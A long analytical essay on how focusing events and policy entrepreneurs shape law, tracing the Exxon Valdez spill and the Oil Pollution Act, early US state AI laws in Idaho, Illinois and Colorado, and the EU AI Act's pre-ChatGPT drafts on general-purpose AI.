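# Policy entrepreneurs and focusing events in the history of AI governance

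## How a shocking event can turn into a law

AI governance is the body of laws, government orders, technical standards and company commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it followed soon after an event in the news, such as a chatbot's release, a faked phone call or a breach of a company's computers. Political scientists call this a focusing event, meaning a sudden, rare event that the public and officials learn of at about the same time and that draws attention to a harm or possible harm. A policy entrepreneur is a person or organisation that invests time, money or reputation in getting a particular policy adopted. Both terms belong to the study of agenda-setting, which is how governments come to attend to some problems and neglect others. This research is relevant to AI because the remedy that a legislature adopts after a scandal is often one that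 somebody drafted before it, sometimes for a different problem.

### Three streams and a window

Officials are responsible for far more problems than they can think about. They shift their attention from one problem to another, and they seldom have the months or years it takes to develop a workable new solution to the one they are considering. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) gives the title of biggest work of fiction in policy studies to the textbook account, in which officials notice a problem, experts work out several ways to solve it, and the officials pick the best.

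In 1972 Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed the garbage can model of how organisations make decisions. Problems, solutions, people and occasions for a decision accumulate more or less independently, and the outcome depends on which of them happen to be present at the same time. The mix includes "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". The political scientist John Kingdon applied the idea to US federal policymaking in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) and gave it more structure. In his multiple streams framework, policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics come together.

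The problem stream consists of the conditions that people want government to address. Officials learn about them through statistics, reports on existing programmes and disasters, which can draw attention to a problem in a day. In the policy stream, specialists propose, criticise and amend ideas, often for a decade or more, and the ideas that survive are workable and acceptable to enough people. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what organised interests want and what politicians take the public mood to be. The streams develop mostly independently, so a finished bill can go unused while nobody worries about its subject, and a notorious problem can lack any solution that a legislature would pass.

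On this theory, a shock becomes law roughly as follows. The event pushes a problem up the agenda. Someone with a proposal already drafted presents it as the solution, which Kingdon called coupling. The officials with power to adopt it must then want to, perhaps because voters are watching or because an election has just changed who the officials are. While these conditions hold, a policy window is open, meaning that the proposal has an unusually good chance for a short period. A campaigners' guide from the Commons Library, summarising Kingdon, lists the ways windows close: the problem seems fixed, people decide that nothing will happen, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single alternative emerges. Most windows close before anybody has used them, so Kingdon warned that once one opens "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch".

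Reaching the government's agenda and being adopted are separate steps for a policy. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) asks why some problems reach the agenda and why governments never adopt some of the policies that reach it.

The framework is also too easy to apply in hindsight. Cairney complains that most scholars use it superficially, borrowing the metaphor without tying its parts to evidence. Once a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some favourable politics, and claim that they came together. That claim is informative only if the historian can date each of the three separately.

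### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" without defining it tightly. Thomas Birkland gave it a tighter definition in 1997, and *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, which he co-wrote with Petridou, Sparf and others, still uses it. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. People can reasonably call it harmful or see in it the possibility of greater harm later. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously".

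Because the event is sudden and everyone learns of it at once, officials and companies have no time to settle on an account before everybody else hears the news. Because it is rare, it isn't treated as just another statistic, as most car crashes are. Concentrated harm produces identifiable victims, who can organise and testify. The term includes the word "potential" because nobody can know beforehand whether an event will move the agenda. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the disasters and industrial accidents it studied changed the dominant issues in their field, and that interest groups then fought to expand or contain the discussion.

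The definition excludes some very large crises. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) concludes that COVID-19 did not meet the classic definition. The pandemic dominated the agendas of Congress and the press, but experts had expected something like it, it unfolded over months, and it was not confined to one place. The paper adds that the boundary is not sharp, because case counts that rise quickly enough can force an issue onto the agenda much as an explosion would.

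A successful product launch, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, also meets only part of the definition. It is sudden, at least to outsiders, and officials and the public can try the product in the same week. Whether it is rare depends on the product, since companies release software constantly and few releases surprise anyone. The harm criterion is harder to meet. A popular launch need not injure anyone on the day, and it can suggest future harm only to people who already see it that way or are persuaded to, while many others will see a useful tool. The possible harm is also not concentrated in one place or group. Teachers, translators and voters might each have a different complaint and want a different law. A launch therefore gives advocates an audience but leaves open what the problem is. After a tanker wreck, by contrast, people argue about blame and remedy but agree that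 the oil on the beach is a harm. Scholars with looser definitions, who count court rulings and political developments as shocks, would readily include a launch.

Even a plain malfunction becomes an event only when people publicise and interpret it. *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023) traces an example from September 2020. A Twitter user posted two long images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, so that the site's cropping algorithm would display only one of them. Both times it showed McConnell. The post spread, other users repeated the test with different faces, including characters from *The Simpsons*, and journalists published the screenshots. Twitter abandoned the algorithm and said it had been wrong to let any algorithm decide which part of an image to show.

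Shaffer Shane credits the outcome to a format anyone could copy and to evidence that kept its meaning as people shared it. The format also spread a problem definition, which is an account of what went wrong and who is responsible. Such an account makes some remedies look natural and others irrelevant. Users who saw a racist algorithm asked Twitter to remove it. Had they blamed a wider set of choices about data, staffing and testing, removal would have seemed only a small part of the answer. Thousands of recorded AI failures never reach an audience this large. Deciding that one of them is a crisis is a political act, as Petridou and colleagues put it. People who would lose from a remedy have reason to call the same failure a glitch.

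### Entrepreneurs, coalitions and people with a favourite tool

Kingdon described policy entrepreneurs as people who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", and Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* repeats the phrase as advice. Policy entrepreneurs may be legislators, civil servants, company lobbyists, academics or angry parents. According to Petridou and colleagues, they find an unmet need and choose a remedy, take on the personal, political or financial risk of promoting it, and build a team.

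Policy entrepreneurs do much of their work before the event. They define the problem to suit their remedy, in terms that busy officials can absorb. Cairney's example is tobacco control, whose advocates combined the medical evidence with harm to children, estimated the economic cost of smoking and called it an epidemic. Entrepreneurs also keep a draft current and soften it in the years when nobody is interested, so that likely opponents have already had their say. They choose where to submit it, since a proposal that failed in one committee may pass in another, in a state legislature or as an attachment to a bill that must pass. Alliances bring votes and expertise that they lack. How much entrepreneurs can achieve seems to depend on the size of the political system. Kingdon thought those in Washington resembled surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney reads later studies as showing that entrepreneurs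 in smaller systems can sometimes make the wave, which is relevant to laws from American states.

An advocacy coalition consists of groups and officials who share basic beliefs and work together on policy for years, through defeats and changes of staff. A policy entrepreneur, by contrast, may be one person who contributes for only a few well-timed weeks. Coalition members tend to interpret each new event according to their existing beliefs, so two coalitions can each become more confident in their own remedies after the same accident. Entrepreneurs often belong to a coalition, though some gain influence by brokering between two.

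Other advocates are committed to a particular policy tool. Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons called such a group an instrument constituency in their study of emissions trading, a system in which firms buy and sell permits to pollute. Environmental economists, consultants, think tanks and companies hoping for a new market developed and promoted the system together, and some of them built careers on it. Daniel Béland and Michael Howlett later described the result as solutions that chase problems. If a tax reduced pollution faster than permits, a coalition devoted to clean air might switch to the tax, while people devoted to permits would be more likely to keep them and look for something else to trade. Their expertise is real and helps a legislature that needs a worked-out tool quickly, but the legislature may adopt the tool with the best-organised supporters when another would do more to reduce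 the harm.

### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990

On 16 March 1989 Representative Walter B. Jones of North Carolina introduced H.R. 1465, the bill that became the Oil Pollution Act, according to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline from the US oceans agency NOAA. Eight days later the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled almost 11 million gallons of crude oil. President George H. W. Bush signed the Act seventeen months after the spill. It made spillers liable for cleanup and damages, activated a compensation fund and required new tankers to have double hulls.

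*Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989), written while the oil spill bill was still pending, traces the idea to hearings in 1975 and describes seven earlier attempts that failed.

| Congress | What was happening | What became of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 94th (1975–76) | The Ford administration sent a draft in July 1975 | A House committee approved it; it died at adjournment |
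| 95th (1977–78) | Argo Merchant spill, 8.5 million gallons; Amoco Cadiz, 68 million | The House passed it 322–59; the Senate passed a different bill ten days before the session ended |
| 96th (1979–80) | Ixtoc I blowout, 125–140 million gallons; toxic waste at Love Canal | The House passed it 288–11; negotiators dropped oil from the Superfund law on hazardous waste |
| 97th (1981–82) | The Reagan administration opposed it | It went no further than committee |
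| 98th (1983–84) | The administration changed its position in May 1984 | The House passed it within a Superfund bill; the Senate did not act |
| 99th (1985–86) | Both chambers passed versions | Talks failed, but a tax to finance the fund became law, on condition that Congress later set the fund up |
| 100th (1987–88) | Congress extended the deadline for doing so to the end of 1990 | The House passed it within a budget bill; negotiators dropped it |

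Jones was a policy entrepreneur, and the last column shows the committee searching for forums by attaching the bill to one piece of legislation after another. The events in the middle column suggest that size alone does not turn a shock into a law. Ixtoc I released more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez, but it happened off Mexico, and the Amoco Cadiz broke up off France, so neither did its main harm to an American community with its own members of Congress. In 1980 another focusing event, Love Canal, competed for the same policy window by drawing Congress's attention to hazardous waste. The resulting waste law took the name "Superfund", which had first belonged to the oil proposal.

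For most of those years, the bill was blocked by a dispute over preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject. House versions generally overrode state liability laws, and the Senate would not agree. Even after the Exxon Valdez spill, Jones's committee voted 26 to 16 on 21 June 1989 to keep a broad form of preemption. Within three days, three more vessels had spilled oil off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and in the Houston Ship Channel. In November the full House reversed the committee's position, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws*, and then passed the bill 375 to 5. The bill stalled again in negotiations with the Senate. The following June, the Texas Observer (1990) blamed the delay on double hulls, which oil companies opposed, and on preemption, which they wanted. Crow (1990), in *Watching Washington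 Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, thought that new accidents off New York and Galveston might restart the talks. The final text, which passed in August with no votes against it, left states free to impose stricter liability.

NOAA's *It Took More Than the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (2015) concludes that the spill alone was not enough to get the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 passed. DeLeo and colleagues report a similar pattern in other research, in which policy windows tend to open after repeated experience of the same problem rather than after a single event.

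The spills helped the compensation fund mostly by creating an opening for an existing plan, rather than by changing minds. Jones remarked that H.R. 1465 "looks a lot like the bills of previous years". The preemption vote is harder to interpret, because members who gave in to public pressure and members who had changed their minds would have voted the same way. The double-hull requirement came from elsewhere. Jones's account of fourteen years of bills doesn't mention it, and in the summer of 1989 House leaders were planning to add prevention and response to what had been chiefly a compensation measure. But the idea was older than the spill, since an Alaska Legislature file from 1989–90 notes that the oil industry had "long argued" against double bottoms because they could make a stranded ship capsize or sink. The statute thus combined a long-standing compensation bill with an existing engineering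 proposal that now had majority support.

### Testing for a prior proposal and for fit

The oil case suggests two tests for any law that follows a shock. The first is whether there was a prior proposal, meaning a dated document that set out the remedy before the event advocates later used to argue for it. This test requires the document itself, because after a disaster many people remember having foreseen it, and a comparison of the document with the law, provision by provision. H.R. 1465, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Oil Pollution Prevention, Response, Liability, and Compensation Act of 1989* (1989), shows that the liability limits and the fund were proposed before the Exxon Valdez spill, but it does not show this for everything Congress added over the next seventeen months.

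The other test is fit, meaning how far a policy would have prevented or reduced the harm that prompted it, had it been in force and obeyed, and how much it would have harmed other things. Four questions make fit easier to judge, and the double hull example shows why one question is not enough.

**Does the rule address the cause?** Alaska, the industry and the Coast Guard had already sensibly agreed that tankers meeting ice would slow down and stay in the tanker lanes, but the Exxon Valdez left the lanes at sea speed. A second hull limits the consequences of such conduct but does not prevent it. DeCola (2009), in *A Review of Double Hull Tanker Oil Spill Prevention Considerations*, observes that prevention efforts lean disproportionately towards engineering, because equipment is easier to fix than people and organisations. The Act's lesser-known rules on pilots, tug escorts and the number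 of people on the bridge came closer to addressing the cause. Liability addresses it indirectly, if at all, by making carelessness expensive.

**Would it have covered this event?** A double hull would not have prevented the spill but would probably have made it a good deal smaller. A 1989 Coast Guard study, which DeCola summarises, used the tanker's actual damage to recalculate the spill for three other hull designs. They would have cut the outflow by 25 to 60 percent, keeping roughly 2.7 to 6.6 million gallons in the ship. However, only one of the three had ballast tanks along the sides as well as a double bottom, and the design that performed best in groundings, with a bottom space 19 feet deep, was too unstable after damage to be realistic. Advocates in Alaska went further, claiming that a double hull would have stretched a five-hour loss over 12 to 24 hours and reduced the cleanup effort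 by 75 percent. Henry Marcus, who chaired a National Research Council study of tanker design, said that the impact would have punctured both hulls, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC: Double Hulls Not a Sure Cure for Tanker Spills*.

Even if the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 had passed a few years earlier, the Exxon Valdez might still have been sailing lawfully with one hull, because Congress gave owners up to 25 years to retire single-hulled ships. The National Academies put the double-hulled share of the world's tankers at 4 percent in 1990 and 10 percent in 1994. The fund in the 1989 bill offered up to $1 billion per incident, but Environment Hawai'i's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* puts the cost of two years of cleanup at more than $2 billion.

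**Does it cover the more common forms of the harm?** The event that made the news may be unusual. Of nearly 10,000 tanker spills in an industry database that DeCola cites, about 84 percent involved less than 2,155 gallons. Spills as large as the Exxon Valdez's were therefore rare, but the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found that spills above a million gallons had dominated the total volume spilled for two decades. The kind of accident matters too. In a collision, the Coast Guard's alternative designs would have spilled 22 to 52 percent more oil than the original ship. Later engineering studies favoured double hulls overall, with up to 67 percent fewer spills in some scenarios, though collisions still produced larger spills on average. The record at sea is less decisive. DeCola reports that double-hulled tankers spilled less than the oldest single-hulled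 ones but about as much as newer single-hulled ships with separate ballast tanks, and warns that the data were limited.

**What else does it restrict?** The double hulls required by the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 are harder to inspect and maintain, and some designs can become unstable during loading. Strict liability also changed who would carry oil, and where. Even before the Act passed, at least four barge companies had stopped taking heavy grades of oil to Maine, which had its own unlimited liability law. Most people would accept those drawbacks for cleaner coasts. A rule about software or speech can restrict far more than the harm that prompted it, including lawful expression, research or the entry of small companies, and these side effects may decide whether the rule was worth having.

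Neither test shows that a law was a mistake. A proposal can wait fourteen years because it is bad, or because it is good but its opponents are in a position to block it, and critics have at least had time to respond to an old draft. An old draft doesn't prove manipulation either, since anyone who expects a danger will prepare for it. Failing to find an earlier proposal is also weak evidence that none existed, because companies and officials keep many of their drafts private.

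A law that follows an event was not necessarily caused by it. The Oil Pollution Act followed the Exxon Valdez spill, but also a string of later spills and the House's retreat on preemption, and the fund's tax would have lapsed if Congress had not acted by the end of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues add that a new law does not by itself show that anybody learned from the event, since many such laws merely send more money to existing programmes. Better evidence would be officials who reversed a recorded position and gave the event as their reason, or a remedy that changed in substance once investigators knew what had happened. Comparison with a similar place that had no such event can also help, if one exists. The Oil Pollution Act's seven earlier defeats make it likely that the spills mattered, but an eighth attempt might have succeeded without them.

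## American AI policy before ChatGPT, 2016 to 2022

Between 2016 and 2022, federal agencies wrote dozens of AI strategies and state legislatures passed some of the first American laws on AI, but no single event prompted this work the way the Exxon Valdez spill had prompted Congress to legislate on oil pollution. Police arrested people whom facial recognition software had misidentified, hiring algorithms discriminated against women, and self-driving cars crashed. None of these incidents dominated discussion of AI policy, so advocates had to find other ways to interest officials in the remedies they wanted.

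### The events that federal agencies cited

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), by the Purdue University political scientist Daniel Schiff, analysed 66 documents from January 2016 to December 2020 that the federal government had posted on AI.gov as its key statements on AI strategy. Schiff removed one duplicate and two documents that barely discussed AI, which left 63, mostly from executive agencies. These ran to about 2,300 pages, in which Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs according to the problems, solutions, events and statistics they contained.

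Schiff defined events more broadly than Birkland, including technical advances, victories at games, military developments and industry's adoption of AI. Schiff called these events "traditional" because they suit a policy of promoting growth and national strength, and grouped scandals, disasters and protests separately. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, but only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, and traditional events made up nearly 96 percent of all mentions. In a typical passage from 2019, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence cited machines that could beat people at chess and Go. Similarly, 31 documents used economic, technical or strategic statistics, while 13 used statistics on harms such as poverty or unfair treatment.

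Many of those traditional events would not count as focusing events under the stricter definition, which requires actual or possible harm. The agencies mostly cited good news and foreign competition.

Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents, compared with 59 for innovation and 37 for geopolitics. But innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four. The most common problem raised was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits. Four solutions made up 53 percent of those proposed: cooperation between government and industry, research and adoption, access to data, and a better-trained workforce. Agencies also tended to value ethics as a means to adoption. The Commerce Department, for instance, warned in 2020 that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". If the problem is slow adoption, research grants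 and training look like natural solutions, and redress for someone the police have wrongly arrested looks secondary.

Schiff suggests that some ethical reforms, such as redistributive taxes, went beyond what American policymakers would accept, while others had not been turned into workable policies. In 2019 the federal standards agency NIST reported broad agreement that technical standards should reflect ethical concerns, but added that "it is not clear how that should be done". Agencies also kept to familiar duties. The road safety regulator, for example, could take up driverless car safety more comfortably than inequality.

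Schiff did all of the study's labelling alone, so nobody knows how closely a second reader would have agreed. Executive agencies may also be less inclined than politicians to write about scandals, so scandals could have influenced legislators without appearing in these documents.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) wrote that high-profile cases of discrimination, secrecy or surveillance had "driven policy shifts". Their examples were the pushback against a British visa algorithm, a California law requiring bots to identify themselves, and an Illinois law on video job interviews. Schiff thinks such incidents had limited influence. The two positions are compatible because Schiff studied federal documents and none of the three examples is federal.

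### Stories and expert information in legislators' inboxes

State legislators were as willing to read emails about the ethical harms of AI as emails about economic competition. In late 2021, for the study *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six versions. Some versions told a story and some gave expert information with a fact sheet, while a control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. All the emails invited the recipient to a webinar about AI.

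The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Offices responded about equally to the ethical and competitive emphases, and *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff 2024) reports that this was true regardless of party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed AI laws.

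These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices clicked on the control email. If six in a hundred did, a 34 percent increase would bring the number to about eight. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so the difference probably came from their content, though a link to a story may be more inviting than a link to an organisation's home page.

A click shows that somebody, possibly a junior staff member, noticed an email, but not that the legislator changed position or sponsored a bill. Four other experiments, run with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, measured outcomes closer to lawmaking. *Limits of Lobbying* reports no evidence that expertise from lobbyists changed the positions legislators took in public, although the same information had an effect when a legislative staffer provided it. The sender may matter in other ways too. *Emails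 with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes a Penn State study in which policymakers engaged more with emails about substance use research when the sender described personal experience of substance use.

The experiment showed that an incident can still attract readers after it has left the news, which is useful for a policy entrepreneur to know. But it did not compare an old incident with a new one, so it can't show how much an advocate gains from a focusing event.

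### Nineteen state laws, six of them regulatory

State legislatures considered about 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) identifies 19 enacted measures aimed specifically at AI, excluding those on driverless vehicles and general data privacy. Thirteen of them studied AI, encouraged it or improved the government's ability to deal with it. Alabama, New York and Vermont set up commissions, Mississippi called for a computer science curriculum that included AI, and one Alabama resolution only commended the state's technology industry. None of the 13 would have prevented a wrongful arrest or an unfair rejection, although a commission may prepare the way for a good law.

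The other six set rules:

| Law | Main requirement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 118 (2019) | Public access to the workings of tools that assess defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois HB 2557 (2019) | Notice and consent before AI analyses a video job interview | Unanimous |
| Illinois HB 53 (2021) | Reports on the race and ethnicity of applicants when AI alone selects people for in-person interviews | Some Republicans opposed it |
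| Colorado SB 169 (2021) | Insurers to test their algorithms for discrimination and report the results | Party-line vote |
| Colorado SB 113 (2022) | Limits on facial recognition in policing and schools | Democrats and some Republicans |
| Alabama SB 56 (2022) | No arrest on the basis of facial recognition alone | Not studied |

Jacobson and colleagues studied the first five, treating the two Illinois laws as one case, and left out Alabama's because they could not get enough records. Alabama's rule most directly addressed a harm that had already made the news, wrongful arrests like that of Robert Williams. But it only requires a second piece of evidence, which could be weak, such as a witness picking the same wrong person from a photograph.

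### Subsystem shopping in Idaho

Political scientists call a field such as education or criminal justice a policy subsystem, because it has its own experts, interest groups and recurring disputes. Jacobson and colleagues call it "subsystem shopping" when an advocate chooses the field where a proposal will meet the least resistance. The advocate may stay with the same committee and change what the bill is about, whereas Representative Jones's committee tried one legislative vehicle after another for its oil bill. AI suited subsystem shopping because it had no settled field, and a bill about an algorithm could be a bill about policing, privacy, business or technology.

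Idaho's law grew out of a debate over bail. Some courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial or commit another offence if released. Reformers hoped that such tools could replace cash bail, under which people who can't pay may stay in jail. That threatened the business of companies that insure bail. Jeff Clayton, the executive director of their trade group, the American Bail Coalition, was central to drafting the bill and supported its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney.

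The first version of the bill would have required proof that the software was free of bias, though it was unclear how anyone could prove this. Supporters told a House committee that these tools could introduce racial bias, but the argument was poorly received. One Republican denied that the bias existed. Mark Manweiler, who represented Idaho's criminal defence lawyers, said that cash bail was the real unfairness and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem".

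Chaney and Clayton then argued instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor, because companies could treat the weights as trade secrets. Clayton told the committee that transparency was worthwhile whether or not the problem of bias was solved. Some legislators who had opposed the bill became interested after a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Chaney spoke about constitutional violations that people accept because technology is involved. By this stage the bill was much less about bail and more about how government uses AI, a subject on which the parties had no fixed positions.

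The bill passed the committee narrowly. Chaney agreed to amendments that removed the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, and the legislature then approved it unanimously. The law opened all documents about the tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

The demand for the bill came from an industry protecting its business. The Medicaid lawsuit may have changed a few minds, but nothing suggests that it created that demand. The law addresses only part of the problem. Defence lawyers and researchers can examine the software and may find bias in it, but the law doesn't require anyone to correct what they find. It also does nothing for defendants who are in jail because they can't afford bail, and if it discouraged courts from using the tools, it may have kept more of these defendants in jail.

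### The Illinois video interview law

The Illinois law of 2019 covers employers who ask applicants to record video interviews and then use AI to analyse them. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis*, an employer must tell applicants beforehand that it may use AI, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it considers, and get their consent. The law also limits who may see the videos and requires employers to delete them within 30 days of an applicant's request.

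Stix and Maas listed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act as a law driven by incidents, but its legislative history offers little support for this. The House labour committee approved the bill without debate. Jacobson and colleagues found no serious outside pressure for or against it, only three witnesses who registered their support at a House committee hearing, two of them for the Chamber of Commerce. On the House floor, its Democratic sponsor, Representative Williams, presented notice as acceptable to both parties for any technology, and drew on shared worries about surveillance and data. A Republican colleague called it a good "personal protection bill". The legislature passed it unanimously in May 2019, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *Illinois House and Senate Pass Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*. News stories about hiring software may have inspired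 the bill, but it did not pass because of any particular scandal.

The law was useful as a privacy measure but poorly suited to preventing discrimination. An employer could notify every applicant, obtain their consent and still use software that marked down women or people with foreign accents. Consent was also a weak protection because, as JD Supra noted, the employer did not have to consider anyone who refused. Hunton's *Illinois Seeks to Impose Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that the text did not define artificial intelligence and contained no provision for enforcement or damages. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notice alone could even give employers cover to use the systems.

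The 2021 amendment dealt with discrimination more directly. It requires employers who rely solely on AI to choose people for in-person interviews to report the race and ethnicity of those they interview, reject and hire. State officials must analyse the figures and report each year on whether they show racial bias, according to FindLaw's *Report of demographic data*. Such a report could reveal a pattern of unfair rejections, but only after applicants had been turned down, and it would miss discrimination based on sex or disability. An employer could also have a manager glance at the scores and argue that it no longer relied "solely" on AI, so the duty didn't apply.

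Illinois later adopted a rule that fits the harm better. Since January 2026, state law has prohibited employers from using AI in employment in ways that discriminate, even unintentionally, as Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Enacts Legislation to Protect against Discriminatory Implications of AI* explains. The little-noticed 2019 law may have been a step towards this one, or it may have let legislators feel for several years that they had dealt with the problem.

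### Why agreement between the parties narrowed

The two Colorado laws show how much the choice of subject could affect a bill's support. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the 2021 insurance bill, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. The facial recognition bill a year later was a stronger form of regulation, yet some of the Republicans who had argued against the insurance bill voted for it. All six academics who gave evidence supported it. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and the other from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. A representative of the state's police chiefs wanted a pause in new purchases.

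Jacobson and colleagues see subsystem shopping here too, because combining schools with policing moved the debate away from the parties' usual dispute over crime. Their explanation is plausible, but they infer the strategy largely from the result. The bills also differed in whom they would burden and how well opponents had organised, and two votes are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

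They also emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2 percent. Of those who answered, 65 percent wanted to start regulating AI immediately, and 73 percent, including 70 percent of the Republicans, considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed more about methods and particular uses. Among Democrats, 67 percent favored formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, and 51 percent thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans.

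Legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, and no legislators from California or Texas took part. The sample was small, with roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Gaps between the parties of less than about 18 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance, so the survey could easily have missed real disagreements. The large gap on policing is therefore more trustworthy than the apparent consensus on regulating soon.

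The paper argues that this consensus was partly an illusion. Democrats could accept a notice requirement as a first step towards stricter rules, while Republicans could accept it as an easy way to approve the technology and avoid those rules. The disagreement emerged when a bill required more than notice, or when its supporters tied AI to an issue that already divided the parties, such as racial discrimination. Lobbying also changed as AI developers became better organised. The paper predicts that established industries like bail insurance, which had a commercial reason to want limits on AI, will adapt or disappear.

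This explains the Illinois votes well, since Republican opposition appeared when the legislature moved from requiring notice to requiring reporting on race, but it explains less about timing. Colorado's bipartisan vote came after its party-line vote, which suggests that the subject and the opponents mattered more than the year. The study covers only laws that passed, so it cannot show how many bills failed because of partisanship. For the years after 2022, it cites growing partisan divisions in public opinion and the renaming of the federal AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But its appendix lists thirteen later federal AI bills with bipartisan support, on subjects from election deepfakes to children's use of social media.

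## The ChatGPT launch and Europe's rules for general-purpose AI

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the European Union had already spent nineteen months negotiating a law on AI, the AI Act. The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the elected European Parliament each amend the proposal, and negotiators from all three then agree on a final text in meetings called trilogues. The dated drafts from this process show which of the AI Act's rules for systems like ChatGPT were written before ChatGPT was released.

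### General-purpose AI in the early drafts

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as selecting job applicants. As CMS's *General purpose AI models and measures in support of innovation* (2024) explains, risk depended on a system's intended use, not on the characteristics of any model. This suited software built for one task, but a system that answers questions on any subject has no single intended use, so it was unclear what its developer would have to do.

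Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, introduced the first clause on general-purpose AI in the drafts of the AI Act, and it was an exemption for developers. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the draft of 29 November 2021, under which releasing a general-purpose system would not "as such, trigger any of the requirements" of the law. A company that used the system for a high-risk purpose would have to comply instead.

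France took over the chair in January 2022 and deleted it. The French draft applied some of the high-risk requirements to developers whose general-purpose systems might be used in high-risk ways. The Czech government, which chaired next, kept these developers within the law but left the Commission to decide later how the requirements would apply to them.

Member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the resulting text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT's release. It appears in full in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The Commission would have had up to 18 months after the law took effect to adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. Developers would then have had to check their own compliance, keep technical documents for ten years and give necessary information to companies building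 high-risk products on their systems. They could have avoided these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release. The provisions on general-purpose AI had not changed since the Czech draft of September, according to *AI Act and Open Source*, a timeline by Open Future, a think tank that campaigned for open-source exemptions. ChatGPT therefore did not influence those provisions.

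### Three remedies on paper before the launch

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, was lobbying over the AI Act in 2022, a year before its better-known letter calling for a pause in AI development. In a position paper published before the French draft, it argued that the Act should cover general-purpose systems by default, because software spreads to new uses faster than the EU can legislate. It also wanted the systems' creators to share responsibility with the European companies using them. Risto Uuk, who worked at the institute, made the case again in a newspaper article with Kris Shrishak.

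That autumn the institute published a letter from ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now. The letter argued that a few wealthy companies made these systems, and that one system could support several hundred products, all of which would inherit its faults. The signatories did not necessarily share the institute's wider concerns. *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had called the Slovenian article the most important of the Council's changes for longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future. The post presented even an exemption as progress, because it meant that "regulating general AI is on the table".

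Lilian Edwards, a legal scholar writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, made a more practical case for covering developers, arguing that a company that adapts someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data or make the developer change anything. She objected that the Slovenian draft freed Amazon, Google and Microsoft from responsibility for systems that only they could properly test and modify.

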